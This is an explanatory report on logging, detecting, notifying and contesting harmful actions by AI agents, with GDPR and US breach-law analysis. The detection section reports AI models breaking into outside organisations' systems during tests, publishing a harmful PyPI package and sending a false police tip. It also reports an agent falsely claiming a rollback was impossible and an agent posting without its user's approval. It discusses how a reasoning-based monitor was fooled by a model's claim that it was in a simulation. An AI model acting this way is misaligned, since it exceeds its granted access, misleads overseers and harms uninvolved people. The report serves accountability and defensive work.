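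The confirmation should mean that the entry has reached durable storage outside the agent's computer. Microsoft's tutorial starts with a log held in memory, which a crash would erase, and recommends permanent storage for real use.

If the agent can't act without a working log, a fault in the log can stop all its important work. Delaying some actions, such as blocking a stolen password, does harm. An operator can allow a short list of emergency actions in advance and have the gateway record them in a local backup log.

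Losing the external check on the log is less serious than losing the log itself. Agent Flight Recorder lets actions continue when the blockchain that provides this check is unavailable, but the longer the outage lasts, the more time someone has to rewrite the newest events. Letting actions continue is reasonable for routine work because the local record still exists.

### What the protection costs

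The calculations take very little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded 10,000 simulated events in each of 30 runs on one computer. Their complete system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. The increase was therefore about 27 microseconds, although the paper's summary presents the full 47.6 as added time. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the system sealed a batch and prepared the blockchain transaction at that point. It could do this in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

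Figures for other systems are similar or smaller. Nguyen and Husain's system took an average of 23.6 microseconds to add a signed, chained entry. *Governed MCP* (2026), which checks tool calls inside the operating system's kernel, reports 0.73 microseconds for a chained entry.

Aegis is slower because it also checks each call before the call runs. On a local installation, its median was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues timed four steps: extracting the arguments, communicating with the gateway, scanning for risks and checking the policy. They don't list signing, but the other systems' results suggest that it would add little to the total.

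The checks blocked all 48 attacks in a set that the researchers assembled from known techniques, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. They also raised 6 false alarms in 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that contained an "OR" condition, a pattern that also occurs in attacks. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would produce about 120 false alarms, so the time staff spend reviewing them could matter more to a busy operator than the milliseconds.

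None of these tests measured how long a distant server takes to confirm each entry. Confirmation could well take longer than all the hashing and signing, but only actions that change something need to wait for it.

### A protected entry can still be false

Integrity means that an entry hasn't changed since the recorder wrote it, but the entry can still be false. If the deletion tool removes 500 contacts and returns "412 contacts deleted", the recorder will sign the wrong number, and every later integrity check will pass. A hash chain would also have preserved the Replit agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible.

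Crosby and Wallach accept this limit in their design. A dishonest program can insert garbage into the log, and the log guarantees only that nobody can secretly change or hide that garbage afterwards. Similarly, if an intruder takes over the computer that runs Agent Flight Recorder, an auditor can still rely on events whose hashes were already public, but not on anything the recorder writes from then on.

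To find a false entry, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the program that supplied the entry. For Maria's deletion, counting the contacts in the database just before and just after would be enough. If the count fell from 9,000 to 8,500 and nobody else was using the database, the agent deleted 500 contacts, even though the signed entry lists 412.

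## Detecting the harm and telling those affected

Comparing the log with the database exposes a false entry, but someone has to do it. In the cases with published dates, the longest delays came before anyone looked. The best-documented are those Anthropic disclosed between July and October 2026. They show how long an error can go unnoticed at a company that keeps transcripts of what its agents do. They happened in tests and internal runs, not in work for customers, so they aren't evidence of how often agents make such errors in ordinary use.

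### Three months unnoticed, one day to find

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a sealed test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then looked for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

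The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had detected nothing. Evidence of the oldest case had been in a transcript for about three months before the search, which took a day. The notices went out three days after that.

In one incident, a model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, before Anthropic knew about it, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package. The model had no information about their owners. One system belonged to a security company, which became one of the three organisations in the report. The report doesn't cover whether anyone traced the owners of the other 14. The action's write set was a single package, so a list of the people affected has to come from records of who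 installed it.

The July review also missed more runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another party's system. The model changed settings and read one person's personal information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

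Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter checked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Filtering first makes a search of this size practical, but Claude doesn't review any transcripts that the filter wrongly rejects.

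### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. An automated test had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. These dates come from the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

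The tip went to spam, so it never reached investigators, although the police had a copy all along. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (AFP, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Detection took 72 of the 81 days, so faster discovery would have helped much more than faster paperwork.

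The model had already sent the tip when Anthropic ran its scan of 481 million transcripts. Either the scan didn't cover that run, or it missed the tip, or the tip was found but set aside as less severe than the break-ins the scan was meant to find. When a search is designed for one kind of harm, finding no other kinds is weak evidence that they are absent.

### Cases in ordinary use

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could connect AI tools to their Asana data. On 4 June, the company found a fault that could show one customer's data to users at another, and took the server offline. It estimated that about 1,000 customers might have been affected and informed them in mid-June. An alert on unusual agent behaviour would probably have missed the fault, because the agents made ordinary requests and the server returned the wrong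 company's records. Checking that each returned record belonged to the user's own company could have caught it.

In March 2026, according to press reports, an engineer at Meta asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without checking with the engineer first. The colleague followed its advice, which for about two hours exposed company and user data to employees who had no permission to see it. Meta denied that anyone had mishandled user data. The exposure was an indirect effect of the agent's only tool call, the forum post.

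| Case | Setting | Detection time | Tracing time | Notice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July report | Test | About three months | Within 3 days | Within the same 3 days |
| Anthropic's January incident | Test | Six to eight months | Not published | Complete by 9 September |
| False police tip | Internal test run | 72 days | Within 9 days | Within the same 9 days |
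| Asana | Customer use | Up to 34 days | Within about two weeks | Within the same two weeks |
| Meta | Internal work | About two hours at most | Not published | Not published |
| PocketOS | Customer use | Within ten minutes | A day for most bookings, weeks for payments | Not published |

Detection times vary very widely, mostly depending on whether the harm interrupts somebody's work. A missing database does, so people notice it much sooner than a false tip in a spam folder. The table includes only harm that someone eventually found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

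### Alerts and limits

Until July, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling works well for measuring common problems but can easily miss rare ones. The three July incidents occurred in 6 of the 141,006 runs. A random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of those six runs, and about a 0.3% chance of including at least one from each incident.

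Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. In the four incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow alert could have arrived while the model was still working.

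Most operators can start with a simpler rule that triggers an alert on every R3 or R4 call, because the log already records the reversibility class. The Philadelphia case supports this approach. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had not thought of a police tip line. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, any content sent to an outsider is R4, so the alert would have flagged the tip that night.

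If an agent makes 10,000 calls a day and 0.8% of them are irreversible, an alert for each irreversible call means 80 alerts a day, and the people who receive them will soon stop reading them. An operator could reserve immediate alerts for actions that reach outsiders or affect other people's data, and put the rest in a daily list.

A limit on the number of records is cruder but catches errors that no one wrote a rule for. Maria's company might pause any task that tries to change more than 100 contacts until someone has looked at it. The limit has to apply to the whole task, because with a limit of 49 per call, an agent could still delete all 412 contacts in nine calls. A second limit could cap how many people's contacts a task can change, since the inclusion of colleagues' contacts should have prompted a question.

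Alerts help people respond to an irreversible action, but preventing one may require a limit. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for an alert to bring anyone in to stop it. A limit that held the call would have given someone time to step in. An alert after the police tip was sent could not have recalled it, but it would have let Anthropic write to the police the next morning.

An alert is safer if it depends on the tool call and its measured effects rather than on the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its recorded incidents, the live blocking monitors caught them reliably. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the PyPI case, because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true.

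Anthropic's newest tools blocked every case in its October report, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company already knew about these cases when it ran the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools would handle errors nobody has seen yet. Anthropic appears to agree, since it has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

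### Reports from the people affected

Outsiders can find errors that an operator misses, but they need to see the action and know whom to tell. In September 2026, the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 18,000 public posts by AI agents on a small German wiki. The agents had identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. It had chosen not to disclose it until a news agency made it public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. By contrast, the police tip was not public or labelled, and it claimed to come from a person who might know something about the case.

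An operator can make such reports more likely by labelling what its agents send. A line such as "Submitted by an AI agent of Company X, reference K7Q4" would give recipients someone to contact. It would also let recipients reject all messages from agents, which some operators won't want.

Within a company, the system can notify people about an action before anyone suspects a mistake. At 10:43 on the day of the deletion, the system could have sent each of Maria's six colleagues a list of the contacts the agent had just removed. They could identify the real customers more reliably than any monitoring program. If one of them had replied that afternoon, the company could have restored the contacts before the nightly program cancelled 19 appointments.

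These receipts also need limits, because people will ignore them if they get too many. They should be sent for deletions and changes to other people's records, but not for routine edits. They suit colleagues better than customers, most of whom would be puzzled by a message about duplicates in a database.

### Which errors count as data breaches

An operator that finds an error may have a legal duty to report it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. A breach can therefore occur even if nobody outside the company has seen the data.

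| Agent error | Kind of breach under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Emails a customer list to the wrong person | Confidentiality |
| Replaces customers' phone numbers with wrong ones | Integrity |
| Deletes the only copy of a firm's bookings | Availability |
| Makes bookings unavailable until someone restores them | Availability, even if temporary |
| Sends a false tip without exposing or changing anyone's data | None |
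| Buys a shirt that the user didn't ask for | None, unless it also misused someone's data |

Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators, includes both accidental deletion and deletion by an unauthorised person in its examples of lost availability. This makes it hard for a company to argue that there was no security breach because the agent had valid permissions.

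In Maria's case, removing a true duplicate is not a breach, since the company meant to do it and lost no information. Removing a customer's only record because two people share an office address is probably a breach. Whether the company must report it depends on the risk to the people concerned. The company has a saved copy, so the risk may be low. If it is, the GDPR requires only an internal record of the breach. That record would still be enough if an appointment to repair a printer were cancelled, but not if the appointment were to repair someone's home oxygen machine.

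Data-breach laws in California and New York cover only listed kinds of information, such as Social Security numbers. Both apply when someone acquires that information without authorisation, and New York's also applies when someone accesses it without authorisation. Deletion alone generally doesn't trigger either law, so an agent could wipe a company's customer records without creating a duty to notify under them.

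### Deadlines for notice

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data | Data protection regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation | The individuals | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| California and New York breach laws | Businesses that hold the data | The individuals | 30 days after discovery |
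| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier AI models | The state | 72 hours |

The last two laws cover "critical safety incidents", which mainly means events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. On the published facts, the false police tip would not qualify as one. The laws apply to the companies that develop the most capable models, so they would not cover Maria's company or PocketOS. Neither law requires anyone to notify the people whose data an agent deleted. Anthropic gave notice nine days after discovery, which is within California's 15 days and three times as long as the GDPR's 72 hours, but neither deadline applied.

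All of these deadlines run from discovery or awareness, not from the harmful action, so the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted under any of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes the same point about reporting duties in general, and adds that the long search shows how much effort it takes to find out. A company that monitors less will discover less and have less to report. Regulators could reduce this incentive to monitor less by asking how long an incident went undetected as well as how promptly the company reported it.

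The GDPR gives companies some time to establish the facts. Under the Board's guidance, a company counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and it can investigate briefly first. If it can't list everyone affected within 72 hours, it can report what it knows and send the rest later. A company with an index of owners and subjects can probably include the list in its first report.

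When an agent enters another organisation's database, that organisation is responsible for the people whose data it holds. If the GDPR applies to it, its 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach starts when it becomes aware, which may be when the agent's operator writes to it. A vague notice uses up some of that time, because the organisation has to work out which records the agent read before it can warn anyone.

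Practice is unsettled for errors that these laws don't cover. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by their models, and that it was working on a framework. It has also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. White House officials told Axios that reporting and correcting security incidents is "not optional", according to AFP.

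### What a notice should say

Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a notice to individuals has to describe in plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what the organisation has done about it and whom to contact. For an agent's action, it should also say that an agent acted, for whom, and what the recipient can still change. One of Maria's customers might receive this:

> On 14 October, an AI agent working for our sales department deleted your contact details by mistake. As a result, our system cancelled your engineer's visit on 21 October. We have restored your details from a copy, and nobody outside the company saw them. You can choose a new time by calling the number below. If you want a person to review what happened, you can request this by quoting reference K7Q4-9D. We will reply within five working days.

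The new appointment matters most to this customer, so the notice should arrive before 21 October even if the company is still investigating. A colleague's notice would list the deleted contacts and could identify Maria's department without naming her. The colleague needs an organisation to answer for the action, but can get the records back without knowing who typed the request.

The notice should separate confirmed facts from explanations, because early explanations often change. Anthropic's July report called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation, said it should not have relied on the models' statements, and described their reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. The list of effects also grew. The July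 report said that one model had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and the September report added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An organisation that relied only on the July report might not have checked for missing data.

Public reports can't replace individual notices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but a person whose data was in one of those systems could read the whole report without recognising the case.

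### Contesting an action without being a user

Shi and DiFranzo argue that someone who never used the agent can challenge its action only if they are told it happened and given an external action identifier. A coworker, for example, may see that a record has changed without knowing that an agent changed it, and has no access to the agent's interface or log. The identifier lets them refer to the action without that access.

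Shi and DiFranzo count an agent as contestable only if a person can challenge an action and obtain a review or a remedy. A feedback form with no documented review process isn't enough. The only clear example of contestability in their sample came from general work on contestable AI, not from a description of a working agent. The procedure below is therefore a design based on their proposal, and there is no record of how it performs.

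1. The company creates a reference for each person it notifies and links it to the internal action identifier, A-2291 in Maria's case. The reference should be random, so that nobody can guess another person's.
2. When someone quotes a reference, the company checks that it belongs to them. The reference alone shouldn't open any records, because people forward emails.
3. The company stops the deletion of the log entries and the saved copy while the challenge is open.
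4. A person who neither gave the instruction nor approved the action reviews the evidence and decides.
5. The company corrects the data if necessary, logs the correction under the original action, and sends the person the reasons for its decision.

Shi and DiFranzo want the separate views for users, auditors and affected third parties to share one action identifier, so that the explanation a customer receives is linked to the event an auditor can inspect. If the action involved several companies' systems, the companies also need to agree on who is responsible for the correction. Otherwise the calendar service may refer the customer to the sales company, and the sales company may refer them back.

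A late notice can make this right useless. The saved copy of Maria's contacts expires on 13 November, 30 days after the deletion. A notice sent on the last day of a 30-day deadline would arrive just as the copy expired. At the pace of the Philadelphia case, the colleagues would have heard on 3 January, seven weeks too late to recover their contacts from the copy.

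## Personal data inside the log

Maria's colleagues can recover their contacts from the saved copy until 13 November. That copy also holds the details of 396 customers who have never dealt with the agent. Suppose one of them, Ruth, asks the company on 20 October to erase everything it has about her. The company deletes her record from the database, but the copy still contains her name, email address and notes. The log's index by person also lists every record of hers that an agent changed.

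This conflict has no complete solution. A log can't show whose data an agent affected without identifying those people in some way, and a saved copy is useful only if it remains after the original is deleted. An operator can limit how much the log reveals, to whom and for how long, but each limit makes the log less useful to investigators.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says activity logs make an agent's actions auditable and deter abuse, but also create risks. The people who manage the logs may break confidentiality, an intruder may steal the logs, or the operator may reuse them for another purpose, such as adjusting a language model. The AEPD also warns about components that serve many tasks, such as a language model that handles sales, payroll and complaints. The model's log collects personal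 data from all three, and the danger is greater if an outside company runs the model.

### What ends up in the log

Much of this data gets into the log without anyone deciding to record it.

| Part of the record | What it could contain in Maria's case |
|---|---|
| Tool arguments | A search for a customer's name and private email address |
| Retrieved documents | All 9,000 contacts that the agent read to find 412 duplicates |
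| Reasoning text | "Same surname and address, so probably her husband" |
| File paths | A folder named after a customer who complained |
| Error messages | An email address that the database rejected and quoted in the error |

Retrieved documents usually add the most personal data to the log. An investigator wants the model's complete input to establish why an agent acted, but logging it here would mean keeping a second copy of the whole customer database. Reasoning text can also create personal data that the company never had, such as a guess about who is married to whom. Under EU law, personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, so the guess counts even if it's wrong.

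A log can contain personal data even when it doesn't record content. Current desktop versions of Cowork leave content out of their telemetry by default, though some older versions send it unless an administrator has switched it off. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the export always includes users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders and error messages from the API. Anthropic warns that these messages sometimes repeat part of the request that caused the error, and suggests filtering or redacting the data where the customer collects it.

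Even when an administrator turns on content export, sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app export only metadata. An investigator might therefore find the full text of one request but no text for the next, depending on where each session started.

### Redaction, references and separate stores

Redaction removes personal details before the log stores them. A program might replace every email address with the word "email". This is easy to do and can't be reversed, but an investigator then can't tell whether the agent wrote to the right person. Redaction also misses details that have no fixed form, such as "the woman from the bakery".

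Storing a reference keeps more of the evidence. Instead of copying Ruth's contact, the log stores its identifier and version number, and anyone with permission can look up the contact in the database. Without the version number, they may find text that somebody has edited since the agent read it. If the company erases the contact, that protects privacy, but an investigator can no longer use the reference to find out what the agent read.

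Operators can also store events and content separately. The event store records that the agent deleted certain contacts at 10:42, which rule applied and who approved it. The content store holds the instruction, the model's input and its reasoning, and has stricter access controls and a shorter retention period. The AEPD similarly recommends that a shared component, such as a language model, log only the source and type of each request, while each task's own log holds the content.

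That arrangement makes the record less complete. If the model's log contains no content, nobody can use it to check the text in the company's log or restore it if the company loses it. The operator also has to decide which fields are essential before removing any, because a missing field can make it impossible to check whether a rule was followed.

### Pseudonyms that nobody can guess

A pseudonym replaces a name with a code but still lets an investigator see which entries concern the same person. The obvious code, a hash of the person's email address, gives weak protection. Although nobody can calculate the address directly from the hash, anyone can guess addresses, hash each guess and look for a match. With 5,000 first names and 50,000 surnames, there are 250 million addresses of the form first.last at a given company. An ordinary graphics card can calculate more than a billion SHA-256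 hashes a second, so it can test them all in about a quarter of a second. Hashed customer numbers are even easier to recover, because a six-digit number has only a million possible values.

Sharif's draft format stores plain hashes of tool arguments for privacy, and these hashes have the same weakness. Someone could guess an argument that contains one email address, although a list of 412 identifiers is too long to guess.

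A secret key prevents such guesses. Maria's company could calculate each customer's pseudonym as

p = HMAC(k, customer number),

where k is a key that the company keeps outside the log. A thief who steals only the log can't test any guesses without k. When Ruth writes in, a member of staff with access to the key looks up her customer number, calculates p and searches the log for it. The search finds the deletion on 14 October and, if the nightly program cancelled her appointment, the cancellation on 15 October. Most people who read the log never need to know whose pseudonym it is.

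Anyone who has the key can still test guesses. Changing it regularly limits how many entries a leaked key exposes, but also makes it harder to link entries made under different keys. If the company used a new key every month and destroyed the old one, nobody could see that an agent had damaged the same customer's records in August, September and October.

In its draft guidelines on blockchains, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) considers hashes made without a key or a long random value (a salt) generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public blockchain. Even a keyed hash counts as personal data, so a company that uses keyed hashes as pseudonyms remains subject to the GDPR.

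### Destroying a key to erase a person

Encryption lets a company erase one person's data from a store that nobody can edit. The company encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, both in the content store and in the saved copy. To erase Ruth's data, it destroys her key. The encrypted text remains, but nobody can read it.

In Maria's case, the saved copy S-560 would be encrypted with 396 keys, one per customer. After destroying Ruth's key, the company could still restore the other 395 customers' contacts. The log entry would still show that the agent deleted 412 contacts, that Maria approved the deletion, and which colleague entered each contact. But an investigator could no longer check whether Ruth's contact was a true duplicate. If that matters, a reviewer should check before the key is destroyed and record the answer without her details.

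The method depends on several things going right:

- The company has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups.
- It has to remove anything that still identifies Ruth outside the encrypted text, such as a file path or an entry in the index by person.
- It has to know which text concerns her, which is difficult for free text such as notes and reasoning.

When each person's data is encrypted with their own key, text about two people is hard to erase for only one of them. Suppose a note in Ruth's contact record also mentions her husband, who is a customer too. If either person's key opens the note, destroying one key erases nothing. If opening it takes both keys, erasing Ruth's data also erases the note for her husband. The model's complete input is even harder to handle, because the company would have to split it into thousands of pieces, each with its own key. It would be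 simpler to keep references to the data instead, or to delete the whole input after a week.

The EDPB also notes that somebody may already have copied the key, that a future method may break the encryption, and that encrypted personal data is still personal data. These concerns are greatest for a public blockchain, which keeps the encrypted text for as long as the chain exists. A company that stores its own log can destroy the key at once and delete the encrypted text when the retention period ends, so the encryption has to hold for only a year or two.

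### Erasing content without breaking the hash chain

Erasing text from an entry in a hash chain causes the same hash mismatch as tampering. If the hashes are computed over the encrypted text, destroying the decryption key makes the text unreadable without changing the log.

Another method is to keep the personal data out of the chain altogether. For each piece of content, the recorder chooses a long random value r and calculates

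c = H(r, content).

Only c goes into the chain, while r and the content stay in the content store. As long as both exist, an auditor can recalculate c and confirm that nobody has altered the content. Once the company deletes both, c remains and the chain still verifies, but nobody can use c to test guesses about the content. The company should log the erasure and the reason, because otherwise an investigator can't distinguish a lawful deletion from missing evidence.

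The random value r also prevents people from confirming guesses about each other's entries. A Merkle proof gives its recipient the hashes of other entries along with their own. Without r, the recipient could guess the contents of a short, predictable neighbouring entry and test the guess against its hash.

The plain-language summary of the EDPB (2025) guidelines on blockchains calls it good practice to put a cryptographic proof on the chain and keep the data elsewhere, where the company can delete it. An operator that publishes only the root of its log already does this, if the entries below the root contain random values.

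### Retention, holds and access to the log

The AEPD recommends strict retention periods that differ by category of data and by component. For an agent's log, the reversibility class is a useful addition, because a mistake that nobody can undo is more likely to lead to a late complaint. Maria's company might choose these periods, as long as no law requires longer ones:

| Class | Content | Event record |
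|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 7 days | 1 year |
| R1, restorable | 30 days, the same as the saved copy | 1 year |
| R2 and R3, recoverable at a cost or with difficulty | 6 months | 2 years |
| R4, irreversible | 1 year | 3 years |

These retention periods are only illustrative, but known incidents suggest a minimum. Anthropic discovered the false police tip after 72 days, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had nothing left to search. Even R0 calls need a long event record, because reading someone else's email can do harm.

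During a dispute, the company suspends these periods by putting a hold on the evidence. The hold should cover the log entries, the saved copy and any encryption keys. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require a company to keep the data and restrict its other uses, even if the company no longer needs it. A customer who lost an appointment could therefore ask the company to keep the copy beyond 13 November.

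A hold can conflict with another person's request for erasure. If a colleague disputes the deletion while Ruth wants her data erased, the company should work out whether the dispute depends on her contact record. A hold on one action is much easier to justify than a hold on the whole log.

The company should also record who opens the log, when, for which case and what they searched for. Otherwise, someone could use the index by person to look up a neighbour or a former partner. This access record also contains personal data, but it can be short because it doesn't need to include what the reader saw. Someone other than the log's administrator should review it, so that administrators can't approve their own searches.

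### What European law requires

The GDPR has no special rule for agents' logs, so its general principles apply. Data minimisation limits a company to the personal data that its purpose requires, and storage limitation prevents it from keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The possibility that the data might be useful one day isn't a specific enough purpose to justify keeping the model's complete input indefinitely.

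The company also needs a legal basis for logging people who never used the agent. Asking for their consent makes little sense, because a customer could withdraw it and remove the evidence. The likeliest basis is the company's legitimate interests. According to the AEPD, these can cover cybersecurity logging that is necessary and proportionate. If an agent adds other processing on this basis, the company has to pass a test with three parts:

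1. It has a clearly identified, legitimate interest.
2. It needs the data to pursue that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

A record of which contacts the agent deleted should pass easily, since it also protects the customers. A permanent copy of all 9,000 contacts probably fails at the second step, because identifiers and version numbers would serve almost as well. Health data and other special categories also need a separate exemption. This requirement could cover a log entry about a visit to repair someone's home oxygen machine.

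Customers can object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the customer's interests, or it needs the data for legal claims.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in some cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The exceptions that matter most for a log are a legal duty to keep the data and the need for it in legal claims. Ruth's request would therefore not oblige the company to destroy evidence in a live dispute. But the company can't refuse just because it built a log that nobody can edit.

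In its draft guidelines on blockchains, the EDPB rules out technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. The board adopted the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July. In a report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) calls the view that immutability overrides the GDPR a misinterpretation. It also confirms that event logs and transaction identifiers on a chain may be personal data if they help to identify someone, directly or indirectly.

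The final guidelines are cautious about key destruction and advise against putting even encrypted or hashed personal data on a chain. A company that can't delete data from a chain must be able to make it effectively anonymous when someone has a right to erasure (PPC Land, 2026). If no technical solution can guarantee the right retention period, no personal data should go on the chain. The guidelines cover blockchains, but an outside transparency log that never deletes entries raises much the same problem.

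The AEPD expects operators to design logs and agent memory so that people can exercise their rights over both. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. The risks it lists include agents that process more personal information than their task requires, and systems so complex that people find it harder to exercise their rights. The ICO also says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. The report presents the regulator's early thinking and, as Inside Privacy notes, is explicitly not guidance, so it doesn't set rules for logs.

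### Who can see the log after Pankki S

People can also ask what a log contains about them. The leading case began at a Finnish bank identified in court documents as Pankki S. J.M., an employee and customer of the bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. By May 2018, the bank had dismissed him, and he asked it who had looked at his data, on which dates and why.

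The bank refused to name the employees but explained why they had looked at J.M.'s records. J.M. advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname, and the bank had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest. Finland's data protection authority supported the refusal because, in its view, the log data concerned the employees who had looked at the records, not J.M.

The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (June 2023), in case C-579/21, gives people a right to know the dates on which their data was consulted and the purposes. The Court reasoned that log data shows that processing took place, how often it happened and how intensive it was, so the person can check whether the stated purpose is plausible. A company may have to provide a copy of the relevant log information to comply. The right also covers consultations from before the GDPR applied, if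 the person made the request afterwards.

The Court withheld the employees' names. A company must disclose the "recipients" of personal data, but employees who follow its instructions aren't recipients, and they have privacy rights of their own. A person can get the names only if they are essential for exercising that person's rights and the company takes the employees' rights into account. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but did not doubt that the employees had acted on its instructions. The Court said he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information from the bank.

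Ruth could therefore expect an answer such as "Our contacts agent read and deleted your record at 10:42 on 14 October while removing duplicates", without Maria's name. This would probably be different if an employee had used the agent to spy on Ruth, because the Court's limit applies to employees who act on instructions.

The ruling doesn't deal with AI agents. An agent has no privacy rights, so the reason for withholding employees' names doesn't apply to it, unless its name reveals the user's. Outside companies are treated differently from employees, because the Court has held that people can learn the specific recipients of their data. If an agent sends Ruth's details to another company's model, she should be able to find out which company runs it. The AEPD likewise expects operators to tell people about such recipients, and adds that users' prompts may be subject to a justified access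 request.

Agents could make these requests much harder to answer. Maria's agent read 9,000 contacts, and any of those people could ask when and why. If the log listed only the 412 deleted contacts, the company couldn't answer the other 8,588. One entry stating that the agent read the entire contact table at 10:41 to look for duplicates would be enough, without copying every contact into the log, as long as the company can tell who was in the table at the time.

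### Are full logs workplace surveillance?

A log of an agent's work also records the people who give it instructions. Shi and DiFranzo cite Chappidi and colleagues (2025), who found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. With a full log, Maria's manager could see every question she asked, how long she took to approve each action and how often she corrected herself.

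The AEPD calls records about users "hyper-surveillance" when they go beyond what privacy and cybersecurity require. It classes this as a "critical impact", its term for an effect that is certain rather than possible. Staff feel the effect of constant recording from the first day, whereas a data breach may never happen. They may ask vaguer questions or use an unregistered agent, which would make the official log less complete.

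Supporters of full logs can cite the same guidance, in which the AEPD recommends detailed records of what agents process, partly to prevent abuse by employees who use the agents. Without a log, Maria's six colleagues might never learn who or what deleted their contacts. The log also protects Maria because it includes the incomplete question she approved.

These arguments justify recording what an agent does to other people's data, but they give much weaker support for letting managers browse everything an employee types. An operator can record the actions without exposing the prompts by keeping the two in separate stores. The event store could identify the user for every action that changes data or sends it to outsiders. The prompts could stay encrypted until an investigator, with a second person's approval, opens those needed for a specific incident. A written rule against using either store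 to assess performance would address part of the remaining concern, and the access record would show whether managers followed it. Maria's manager could then see that she approved the deletion of 412 contacts, but not how she worded her other requests that day.

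## Who must keep records and who answers for the action

Apart from data protection law, few rules specify what the agent's log at Maria's company must contain. The laws and proposals that require logs apply to particular industries or uses of AI, and they differ in who may see the records.

| Rule | Who must keep records | Minimum period | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Six months | Regulators |
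| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) (same dates) | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | Six months | Regulators |
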